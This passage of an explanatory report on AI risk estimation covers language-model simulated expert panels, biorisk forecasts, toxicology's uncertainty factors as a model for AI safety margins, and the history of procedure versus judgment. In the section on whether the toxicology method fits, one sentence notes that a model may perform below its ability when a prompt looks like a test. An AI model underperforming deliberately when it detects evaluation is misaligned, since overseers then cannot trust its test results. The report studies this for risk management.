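Like Cooke's equal-weight option, this method gives every expert equal weight. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers still helps because critics can identify the estimate they reject. The model still relies on experts' beliefs about what a solved puzzle implies for a real attack, but each belief has a number and a written reason.

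### Simulated panels

The nine risk models need thousands of estimates, far too many for nine volunteers. SaferAI therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce estimates in the role of five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The ransomware model allowed a comparison between simulated and human estimates. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the model multiplies its inputs, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

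In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated estimates implied that attacks were less harmful with current AI than without AI. The main reason the language model gave was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the decrease was a side effect of how it expressed uncertainty. Some baseline ranges had a long upper tail, which raised their average, and the language model often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones.

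Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi process with language models, including the facilitator. (Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyber study.) To test accuracy, they hid one AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and real scores was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points.

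They also checked that the estimates responded to evidence. The correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks when they removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the good results depended on knowing which agents were involved.

These are useful tests, but estimating a missing score from similar scores is much easier than estimating what criminals will do with a new model. On one benchmark, the largest error was for agents that outperformed any the panel had seen, which is also the situation that matters most before a release. The simulated experts also expressed their uncertainty poorly. Their stated ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

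Extra rounds can make a simulated panel look more certain than it should. After the simulated specialists saw the facilitator's summary, the average difference between those played by the same language model shrank from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points, while the average difference between language models playing the same specialist only fell from 4.8 to 4.4. Most of the real diversity came from the choice of language model, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the difference between models, or the spread in the first round, as the better sign of uncertainty.

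A simulated panel does have the advantage that researchers can rerun it. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware questions, the simulated estimates of ransom payments were too low. The briefing listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and a payment of 550,000 dollars if so. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, which gives 165,000 dollars, although the question was about the amount when a victim does pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. But the human answers had revealed the problem, and researchers using only a simulated panel on a new question would have no such warning.

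### Forecasts about biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, whether from an accident or an attack, that kills more than 100,000 people.

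The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent. FRI then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026. If a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but according to FRI's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

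To be consistent, an expert's overall estimate of risk must equal the average of their estimates with and without the new ability, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Someone who says 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent with the ability can therefore give the ability at most a 20 per cent chance, since 0.2 × 1.5 is 0.3. Once they learn that a model has the ability, they should either raise their overall estimate to about 1.5 per cent or admit that the test meant less than they had assumed.

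Participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce a live virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. An annual risk of 0.3 per cent amounts to about 1.5 per cent over five years, far below the 21 per cent in Saeri and colleagues' study. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the 21 per cent covers many more kinds of harm, but the comparison shows how strongly an estimate depends on the question.

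### Checking forecasts when the catastrophe hasn't happened

The main objection is that nobody can score the biological estimates. If the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, there is a 97 per cent chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years. If it is 1.5 per cent, the chance is still 86 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, give the lower one only a 53 per cent chance. A long period without an epidemic can rule out very high rates, as Murray and colleagues point out, but even 50 years without one would be compatible with a risk of nearly 6 per cent a year.

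Researchers can, however, score forecasts of events that could precede a catastrophe. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues scored forecasts of the laboratory trial of 153 novices. Before anyone knew the results, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

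Most forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help them. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would succeed with only the internet and 27 per cent with language models as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that virologists are bad judges of laboratory work.

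In FRI's earlier study, a model did well on a written virology test sooner than participants had expected. In the later study, forecasters overestimated how much models would help people with laboratory work. These errors are consistent with forecasters assuming too close a link between test scores and practical help, at least for models from mid-2025.

Parry and colleagues also ranked the forecasters by accuracy on 12 questions with known outcomes, which is close to Cooke's use of seed questions. The 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole group. (The definition here also counted an outbreak that did a trillion dollars of damage.) Individual forecasters differed far more than that. A quarter of them gave 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, which is 200 times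 as high. Forecasters' accuracy about novices in a laboratory does not seem to determine their views on outbreaks, probably because an outbreak also depends on motives, opportunities and defences that the trial didn't measure.

The results still influenced opinion a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with models and only 5 per cent without, their median estimate was 0.7 per cent. Their median forecast for the success rate with models was 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. A repeat of the trial could prove these success-rate forecasts wrong, but not the 0.7 per cent estimate of outbreak risk.

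Predictions about cyber risk are easier to check because attacks happen all the time. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, the model is probably wrong in some way. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve every BountyBench task, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks in which it both encrypts a victim's data and threatens to publish it. SaferAI expects the increase to be large enough for security companies to see in their records.

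Those records have gaps, since victims often conceal attacks and criminals rarely publicise their failures. Models, criminals' methods and companies' defences also all change at once, so an increase in attacks might have little to do with AI. The cleanest test that Murray and colleagues propose is to publish predictions before a cyber uplift study begins. The study's organisers decide who gets the model, so they can compare the predicted effect with the measured one without guessing what else changed that year.

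## How did toxicology build judgment into safety limits, and does the method fit AI?

Chemical regulators have to decide how much of a substance people can safely swallow every day, but they can't test harmful doses on people. Since the 1950s they have instead tested substances on animals and divided the result by fixed numbers, called uncertainty factors, to allow for what the tests could not show. Experts used their judgment to choose those numbers, and regulators reuse them for each new chemical instead of asking a panel for a fresh estimate.

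### From an animal study to a daily dose

Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and look for the highest dose at which they observe no harm. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than average. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* gives the formula as

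$$\text{RfD} = \frac{\text{POD}}{AF_A \times AF_H}$$

where POD, the "point of departure", is the dose from the animal study, $AF_A$ is the factor for the difference between animals and people, and $AF_H$ is the factor for differences among people. RfD is the reference dose, which other regulators call the acceptable daily intake.

If the animals tolerated 10 mg/kg a day, the reference dose is 10 / (10 × 10), or 0.1 mg/kg a day. A person weighing 60 kilograms could take 6 milligrams a day. If an important study is missing, such as one on reproduction, the regulator may divide by a further 3, which gives about 0.033 mg/kg, or 2 milligrams a day for the same person. Regulators can also add factors when a study was too short or even its lowest dose did harm.

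The starting dose can be unreliable because it depends partly on how many animals were tested. If a dose harms 10 per cent of animals, there is a 35 per cent chance that no animal in a study of ten will be harmed, compared with 0.5 per cent in a study of 50. Small studies are therefore more likely to miss the harm and produce a higher "safe" dose. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, note that doses with no observed effect have sometimes corresponded to effects as large as 25 per cent.

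The benchmark dose, a method from the 1980s, reverses this incentive. Toxicologists choose a response in advance, such as harm to 10 per cent of animals, and fit a curve to all the results to estimate the dose that causes it. They base the limit on the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. If the best estimate is 12 mg/kg, the lower end might be 9 in a large study and 4 in a small one. Dividing by 100 gives a daily limit of 0.09 mg/kg from the large study and only 0.04 from the small one, so a company that wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for a better study. Someone still has to choose the response and the confidence level.

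### Where the factor of 100 came from

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Martin and colleagues describe the number as arbitrary, though it was meant to cover gaps in the evidence. In 1957 an international committee on food additives accepted it "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee's reasons included differences between species, the greater variety of illness among people, the difficulty of estimating how much of an additive people eat, and the possibility that additives strengthen one another's effects.

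By the early 1980s, regulators were explaining the same safety factor of 100 as 10 for differences between species times 10 for variation among humans, and the explanation no longer included combinations of chemicals. In 1981, a committee on pesticides decided that combinations needed no change in method, because the possibilities were unlimited and there was very little data. It did not argue that a factor of 100 was large enough to cover them.

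In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of 10 into a factor of 4 for how the body absorbs, processes and removes a chemical, and a factor of 2.5 for how strongly its tissues react. A World Health Organization (WHO) programme adopted the scheme in 1994 but split the factor for human variation equally, into two factors of about 3.2.

These numbers were based on little data. For the factor of 4 within human variation, Renwick relied on healthy adults' responses to one artificial sweetener and six drugs. He admitted that his limited data would support a factor of 10 just for species differences in how the body processes a chemical, which would have raised the total above 100. He explained that he chose values that multiplied to 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

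The total therefore came before much of its justification. But dividing it up let regulators replace one part with data and keep the rest. For example, rats clear chemicals that depend on a certain liver enzyme about 6.2 times as fast as people do. Using 6.2 instead of the default 4 raises the total from 100 (4 × 2.5 × 10) to 155 (6.2 × 2.5 × 10). Data on another chemical might lower the total.

### Too cautious or not cautious enough

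Some critics think multiplying cautious numbers makes the result far too cautious. Suppose each factor of 10 is enough for 95 per cent of chemicals, and the true differences are independent and spread symmetrically around 1 on a logarithmic scale. Few chemicals would need both factors in full, so a combined factor of about 26 would be enough for 95 per cent of them, and 100 would be enough for 99 per cent.

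Martin and colleagues reply that such calculations depend on the choice of distributions. Body size alone suggests that people are typically about four times as sensitive as rats. If the species differences centre on 4 instead of 1, with the same spread, a factor of 100 covers only about 95 per cent of chemicals, and roughly five times as many fall outside it as when the differences centre on 1.

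They argue that the factors were meant to be adequate, not to cover the worst case. One comparison of 61 cancer drugs found that for 37 per cent of them, the dose that killed a tenth of mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. With dogs the figure was 3 per cent. These patients were seriously ill and usually received the drugs by injection, so the comparison may have little bearing on healthy people eating traces of an additive. But it does show that whether a fixed factor is adequate depends on the animal tested.

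Data on healthy adults suggest that about 9,000 people in a million process chemicals differently enough to fall outside the factor of 3.2. Regulators generally aim for a risk of one to ten in a million. A person outside one factor may still be safe because another factor is larger than necessary, but Martin and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the limits protect people as well as intended. WHO guidance described the acceptable daily intake as "an expression of opinion".

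*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* rejects the charge that the factors are arbitrary, quoting a maxim that an educated mind seeks only as much precision as the subject allows. That is a good reason to use a round number, but not to choose 100 over 50 or 300. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* makes the more practical argument that a standard factor is easy to apply when little is known about a chemical, but concedes that the same factor can overstate the uncertainty about one substance and understate it about another.

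Researchers have tried to measure how cautious the factors are. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, the WHO programme has developed a version of them that uses probability distributions instead of single numbers. The Authority's scientific committee wanted more investigation before regulators adopted such methods as a common approach.

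### Default assumptions

An uncertainty factor is one kind of default assumption, a rule that regulators adopt in advance to fill a gap in the evidence until better data justify departing from it. Cancer regulation shows why they need such rules. Suppose a daily dose of 100 milligrams gives tumours to one animal in ten. If risk falls in proportion to dose, 0.001 milligrams causes cancer in one animal in a million, but if the body repairs the damage from any dose below some higher threshold, 0.001 milligrams causes none. Both assumptions can fit the experiment equally well, and nobody can test the millions of animals needed to tell which is right.

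The US National Research Council examined such gaps in its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It found many points at which scientists had several plausible assumptions and no decisive evidence. Choosing among them was partly a matter of policy, because it depended on how much protection the public should get. Science still limited the choice, since an agency could not adopt an assumption that the evidence contradicted. The Council wanted agencies to publish their defaults as general guidelines, so that they would not pick a convenient assumption for each chemical. (The legal scholar Wendy Wagner later accused regulators of disguising such choices as science.)

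The Council's 2009 report, *Science and Decisions*, recommended that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replace a default only when an alternative was "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. Under a weaker standard, anyone who disliked a limit could reopen it with one favourable study. The Council also warned about unstated defaults. Regulators often left untested chemicals out of their calculations, which in effect assumed that those chemicals posed no risk.

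AI developers can make the same unstated assumption. A capability that OpenAI leaves off its main list because nobody can measure it would count as zero in any later calculation of total risk.

### The chloroform case

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but also produces small amounts of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. American law required EPA to set a health goal for each contaminant at a level with no known or anticipated harm and an adequate margin of safety. In 1994 EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform. It had no data pointing to a safe threshold, so it used its default assumption that any substance causing cancer at one dose carries some risk at every dose.

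A panel of experts then concluded from new evidence that chloroform causes cancer by killing cells, which the body replaces through rapid growth, rather than by damaging DNA directly. Doses too low to kill cells should therefore cause no cancer. In March 1998 EPA agreed and calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion, which included a 1,000-fold margin below the maximum safe dose implied by the animal studies. It proposed 300 instead because chloroform can also harm the liver at lower doses.

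In December 1998 EPA nevertheless set the goal at zero. The agency still thought the new science was well founded, but wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy. Two industry groups sued. The goal was not enforceable, but it could affect the cost of cleaning up contaminated land, where EPA had set chloroform targets as low as 6 parts per billion.

The groups argued that EPA had failed to follow its own rule for departing from the default, without challenging the default itself. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (2000). EPA's guidelines called for dropping the default when there was enough evidence that a chemical worked in another way, and the law required the "best available" science. The judges held that setting a goal above zero would change the result without changing EPA's policy.

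EPA had also argued that its findings were not final and that the zero goal was only interim. The D.C. Circuit called these distinctions "semantic somersaults", because later research might overturn any finding. EPA's strongest argument rested on real uncertainty about how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water. It had assumed 80 per cent and was considering 20 per cent, which would reduce the goal from 300 to 70 parts per billion. The court accepted that this might justify choosing the lowest number in that range, but not a number outside it, such as zero.

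EPA's caution was understandable, because regulators may find it hard to restore a strict limit after relaxing it. But the Board's draft report, released on the day of the hearing, supported the science EPA had already accepted. EPA withdrew the zero goal after the ruling and adopted a goal of 70 in 2006.

An explanation of how chloroform causes cancer displaced the default. Another study in which a few rats stayed healthy would have been much weaker evidence. The closest equivalent for AI is an argument that a model lacks a skill every attacker needs, which Anthropic has made about its recent models. But toxicologists can examine damaged cells under a microscope, while AI developers know much less about why a model fails at a task and whether a better prompt would help it succeed.

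### Safety margins in AI frameworks

AI developers already leave margins, but mostly for a different purpose than toxicologists, whose factors allow for differences between the test and the real world. The early warnings in Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* were meant to provide "an adequate safety buffer" for a model's improvement between rounds of testing.

The size of such a buffer depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a developer tests every six months and measures capability by the length of task a model can finish. If that length doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 between tests, so the alert should be set at about 55 per cent of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, the factor is 2.8 and the alert should be set at about 35 per cent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) provides for adjusting the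 alerts or testing more often if progress makes the buffer too small, but gives no formula.

Anthropic left a margin of this kind for AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company could rule out that a model had reached the AI research thresholds by showing that it could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This is easier to test than whether a model can replace a researcher. Once models can do such tasks, the margin is gone and the company has to judge the harder question directly.

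Developers also allow for the chance that people will get more out of a model after its release. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would consider a full reassessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. It counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements. Like a toxicologist's default, the six-month figure is a simple number used where data are missing. But a single new technique could make far more difference than six months of ordinary progress.

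Google wants its tests to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research abilities, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into drawing those out than Google itself. Google therefore has a default and gives a reason for departing from it. That reason is plausible unless a rival laboratory finds a method that Google missed.

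Other standing assumptions describe the attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) assumes that the well-funded team in its upper biological threshold has help from recent PhDs from leading universities. It compares what this team could do with the new model to what it could do with only the best AI of 2023. Like OpenAI's, this baseline stays fixed, but a team with more or less money could get a different amount of help from the same model.

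The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks for margins more explicitly. It requires elicitation to match "the capabilities of potential misuse actors", as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must also quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their tests and the chance that someone gets around their safeguards. METR's (2025) outline of a safety framework based on the Code calls for "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size.

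*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes setting the limit at "substantial" risk, to leave room before "severe" risk. It recommends a larger study if a confidence interval overlaps the limit. That is good advice if the developer can wait for the results. A developer that can't wait also needs a default for the meantime, which precautionary designations provide.

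### Does the method fit?

Several people have proposed food and drug regulation as a model for AI. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, cites the FDA's testing of food and drugs as a precedent. That year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate committee that AI should go through an FDA-like safety review before wide release, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a detailed study of how such a system might work. These proposals mainly borrow the idea of approval before sale, not the arithmetic of uncertainty factors.

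The gaps in the evidence do correspond fairly well.

| Gap in toxicology | Usual factor | Similar gap in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| From animals to people | 10 | From a proxy task to a real attack |
| From average to sensitive people | 10 | From typical to unusually able attackers |
| From a short study to a lifetime | Up to 10 | From a model at release to the same model with later tools |
| Missing studies | Often 3 or 10 | Stages of an attack that nobody has tested |

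Toxicology's arithmetic fits AI tests badly, however, because a tenth of a test score, unlike a tenth of a dose, may mean nothing. Dividing an 80 per cent threshold by 10 gives 8 per cent, but a model could score 25 per cent by guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options. Uplift has a natural starting point, since 1 means no help, but dividing Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8 by 10 would give 0.28, so a model would pass only if it made people much worse at the task. Dividing only the excess over 1 gives a limit of 1.18, which trials with eight to ten people in each group could not reliably distinguish from no uplift.

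A deeper problem is that AI has no dose-response curve. Toxicologists can measure how harm increases with dose, but AI testers who compare weaker and stronger models can measure only how test scores increase. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that biological tests can measure only intermediate factors, such as whether a model provides relevant information or shortens planning. SaferAI's curves relating test performance to cyber risk have the form needed to calculate a benchmark dose, but their harm values come from experts' estimates.

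AI models are also less stable than the subjects of toxicology tests. Chloroform's chemical properties don't change, and laboratories breed rats to respond alike. An AI model can gain new tools after testing or answer the same question differently a month later, and it may perform below its ability when a prompt looks like a test. A factor based on last year's models might therefore be wrong for this year's.

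Toxicologists could compare animal and human results for dozens of drugs to see how often a factor of 10 was too small. AI researchers have very few comparable pairs of results. CSIS's two examples, in which models helped people write protocols but had no significant effect on laboratory work, suggest a large gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. But one comparison doesn't show how the gap varies between models or tasks, so it can't supply a general factor. Cybersecurity is more promising, since researchers could compare many models' scores on puzzles with their performance on simulated networks and, eventually, in real incidents. In biology, researchers would still lack the comparison with real incidents.

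*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and warns that AI safety practices often depart from established risk management. Published defaults would bring them closer to it, even without numerical factors. For example, a developer could state that it will assume an attacker can get around a model's refusals unless a specified kind of test shows otherwise. Anterola and colleagues move toward this by separating the threshold inputs that are based on outside data from those that are still guesses.

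A published default restrains a developer only if someone can enforce it. The chemical companies won because EPA had written down when it would abandon its default, the law required it to use the best available science, and a court could overrule it. An AI developer usually writes both the default and the conditions for abandoning it, and under a voluntary policy it can change either.

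## What does the history of science say about replacing judgment with procedure?

Toxicology's default assumptions are part of a longer history of using fixed procedures to restrain judgment. Scientists and officials have done this since the nineteenth century, some because they distrusted their own judgment and others because they had to satisfy outsiders who distrusted it. Psychologists have separately tested whether procedures give more accurate answers than judgment does.

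### The perfect skeleton

In *The Image of Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (1992) trace changing ideas of good scientific work through atlases, the large illustrated books that show researchers what a normal liver or a species of plant looks like. An atlas maker must choose what to show, because no two livers are alike and readers need a standard to compare them with.

Eighteenth-century anatomists openly used their judgment to decide what their drawings should show. Bernhard Albinus, a professor in Leiden, published an influential atlas of the skeleton and muscles in 1747. For it, he cleaned and propped up a real skeleton and checked its posture against a thin man standing naked beside it. He then set up two grids at different distances so that his artist could copy the skeleton square by square. He still had the artist correct any imperfections, because the atlas was meant to show an ideal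 skeleton, which no single body quite matched and which only an experienced anatomist could recognise. Daston and Galison call this approach "truth to nature".

Galison explains in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* that correcting images by judgment worked less well as the number of scientists grew, because they made different and sometimes contradictory corrections. A correction could also build a mistaken theory into a picture. *Scientific Forms of Sight* (Galison, 2014) describes the 1906 Nobel ceremony, at which Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared a prize for their work on the nervous system. Golgi showed simplified drawings that fitted his belief that the brain was one continuous net. Cajal thought it consisted of nearly independent cells, a view that later research supported, and he was so angry that he could hardly stay in his seat.

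### Leaving the damage in

From about the 1830s, scientists increasingly tried to keep their own judgment out of their images by following fixed procedures. Daston and Galison call this ideal "mechanical objectivity".

Erwin Christeller's 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs is a late and strict example of replacing judgment with procedure. Christeller advised other anatomists to send their tissue samples to the publisher for purely mechanical reproduction. He admitted that drawings had advantages and that photographs reproduced colour crudely, but considered photographs far better as proof. Some of his samples had ragged edges, which Albinus would have had repaired, but Christeller left them in the pictures to show the limits of the technique.

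Resistance to idealised pictures began before photographs became common in medical atlases, so the camera did not cause this change by itself. In the mid-nineteenth century, the German physiologist Otto Funke drew crystals as he saw them through a microscope, including a yellow tinge that he knew came from the lens. Daston and Galison explain the change partly in moral terms. Scientists had come to see theorising and the love of beauty as temptations, and they admired machines as tireless workers with no theory to defend.

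Christeller's procedure still left him with decisions. He removed dust and cracks from the pictures but kept the torn tissue, so he had to decide which flaws to show. He also supervised the photographers and engravers throughout. Other atlas makers passed the judgment on to their readers. Rudolf Grashey, who compiled X-ray atlases in the early twentieth century, thought no single picture could show what was normal. He printed many, including striking but harmless oddities, and left doctors to decide whether a patient fell within the normal range.

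Around 1900, American surgeons worried that patients would use X-rays against them in malpractice suits. Jurors tended to trust a photograph, but moving the X-ray tube, the plate or the patient could make an injury look worse. The American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read the images themselves.

### Trained judgment

In 1941 Frederic and Erna Gibbs published an atlas of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. They recommended using objective measurements wherever possible, but thought a specialist's most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye" acquired through complete familiarity with the material. In *Objectivity* (2007), Daston and Galison call this ideal "trained judgment", in which experienced specialists interpret evidence with skills that rules do not fully capture.

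Scientists turned to trained judgment because strict procedures were failing at practical tasks. Galison writes that early attempts to classify seizures by analysing the frequencies in an EEG couldn't match expert readers. Trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any rule did. Astronomers who mapped the sun's magnetic field had to remove distortions their instruments produced, because the untouched image would have been useless.

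Trained judgment differed from the kind of judgment Albinus had used. A radiologist used it to find the tumour in one patient's skull, not to draw a perfect skull. It was also ordinary enough to teach in a course, whereas few people had ever claimed they could teach genius.

### Objections to this history

Some early atlases don't fit the sequence well. William Hunter's 1774 atlas of the pregnant womb showed individual bodies, and he claimed to depict each "exactly as it was seen", decades before mechanical objectivity is supposed to have appeared. Daston and Galison reply that Hunter preferred individual portraits partly for their elegance, not because he distrusted his own judgment. He injected one womb with spirits to restore what he guessed was its original shape. They also describe the order of the early styles as a tendency, not a strict division into periods. The reply is fair, but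 it makes their account harder to refute, because they can set aside a picture that doesn't fit if its maker had the wrong motive.

In a review for American Scientist (2008), the historian Jan Golinski admired *Objectivity* but noted that images were only one way scientists pursued the ideal of objectivity. They also used statistical analysis, which he said historians had shown to be just as important. He added that older ideals survive, since field guides to birds still show a composite of each species.

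### Why officials adopt strict rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter, a historian of statistics, argues that officials adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. Trusted experts usually prefer to keep their discretion.

British actuaries in the nineteenth century successfully resisted pressure to replace their judgment with a fixed procedure. Actuaries work out how much money a life insurer needs to pay future claims. In 1853 a parliamentary committee, concerned about unsound companies, asked whether a standard calculation could show which insurers were safe. Leading actuaries said it could not, because two companies with the same figures might have investments of different quality or customers in different health, so an experienced person had to judge each case. The argument was reasonable, but it also protected the actuaries' independence.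 Porter attributes their success largely to their standing as a small profession of gentlemen whom Parliament was inclined to trust.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams and flood defences, had less protection. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book, recounts that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority. A 1936 law then required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. By about 1940, utility companies and railways were attacking the Corps's calculations. The Corps also clashed with the Bureau of Reclamation, a rival dam-building agency that counted benefits differently. Federal agencies tried to settle such disputes by negotiating common rules, which they published in 1950.

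The Corner House, a British advocacy group, similarly argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* that politicians and other agencies could challenge the personal judgments of American engineers more easily than those of French or British engineers, and that numbers gave the Americans something to show their critics. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, adds that engineers used cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up. The rules therefore began as a response to political pressure rather than as an application of economic theory.

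A project passed the test if the ratio of its benefits to its costs was more than 1. But Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) notes that the numbers remained negotiable and changed with political circumstances. In an invented example, a dam costs 100 million dollars and brings benefits of 5 million a year for 50 years. Future benefits count for less than present ones, so analysts reduce them by a yearly discount rate. At 3 per cent, the benefits are worth about 129 million today and the dam passes with a ratio of 1.29. At 6 per cent, they are worth about 79 million and it fails. Adding 1.5 million a year for boating and fishing, still at 6 per cent, raises the ratio to 1.02 and the dam passes again.

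The calculation still made a difference, because people could see these choices and challenge them. A railway company could dispute the discount rate or the value of the fishing, whereas an insurance customer who doubted an actuary's judgment could dispute little except the actuary's competence. Discretion can also hide poor work. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, blames Britain's epidemic of "mad cow" disease largely on a complacent government that had not even built a database of affected herds.

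Porter's thesis explains why officials adopt strict rules, but not whether the rules lead to better decisions. An agency under attack has reason to want a rule it can defend in public even if its engineers would choose better dams without one.

### When formulas beat experts

The strongest case for procedure comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person from the same information. In the clinical method, an expert thinks about the case and reaches a conclusion, while the statistical method uses a formula or table. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two, on questions such as whether prisoners would break parole or students would get good grades. The statistical method did at least as well in nearly all of them.

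*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, confirmed this on a larger scale, comparing expert and mechanical predictions across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts were in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts did relatively worse when the information included clinical interviews, which many of them consider their special strength.

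Formulas have only a modest average advantage over expert judgment, and in many studies the two were about equally good. But a formula is usually much cheaper than a committee, which is a reason to use it even when the two perform equally well. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl found no pattern among the eight studies that favoured the experts. They suspected that these results were partly due to chance and partly due to the experts often having more information than the formula.

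One reason experts lose is inconsistency. A person who rates the same file on two different days may give it two different ratings, while a formula always gives the same one. If $\rho$ is the correlation between an expert's two sets of ratings, and the inconsistency is random, then

$$r_{\text{actual}} = r_{\text{consistent}} \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

where $r_{\text{actual}}$ is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the outcomes, and $r_{\text{consistent}}$ is what it would be if the expert never wavered. With a consistent correlation of 0.50 and $\rho$ of 0.5, the actual correlation is only about 0.35. A formula that copied the expert's own habits would therefore do better than the expert.

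### Choosing what to add up

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed that even a crude formula can be useful. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) includes a study of psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Some years after admission, teachers rated how well each student was doing. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings, while a formula that gave equal weight to a student's test scores, earlier grades and the quality of their previous college had a correlation of 0.48.

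To use such a formula, someone first puts every measure on a common scale, the number of standard deviations a student is above or below the average, and then adds the scores. Suppose one applicant scores +1.5 for tests, −0.5 for grades and +0.2 for college, a total of 1.2. Another scores +0.5, +0.6 and +0.4, a total of 1.5, and ranks higher. A committee impressed by the first applicant's test scores might have preferred that applicant.

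Someone had to know that these three measures were worth including and that higher values were better, but nobody had to calculate the best weights. Dawes thought that experts were good at choosing and recording the relevant facts and much worse at combining them.

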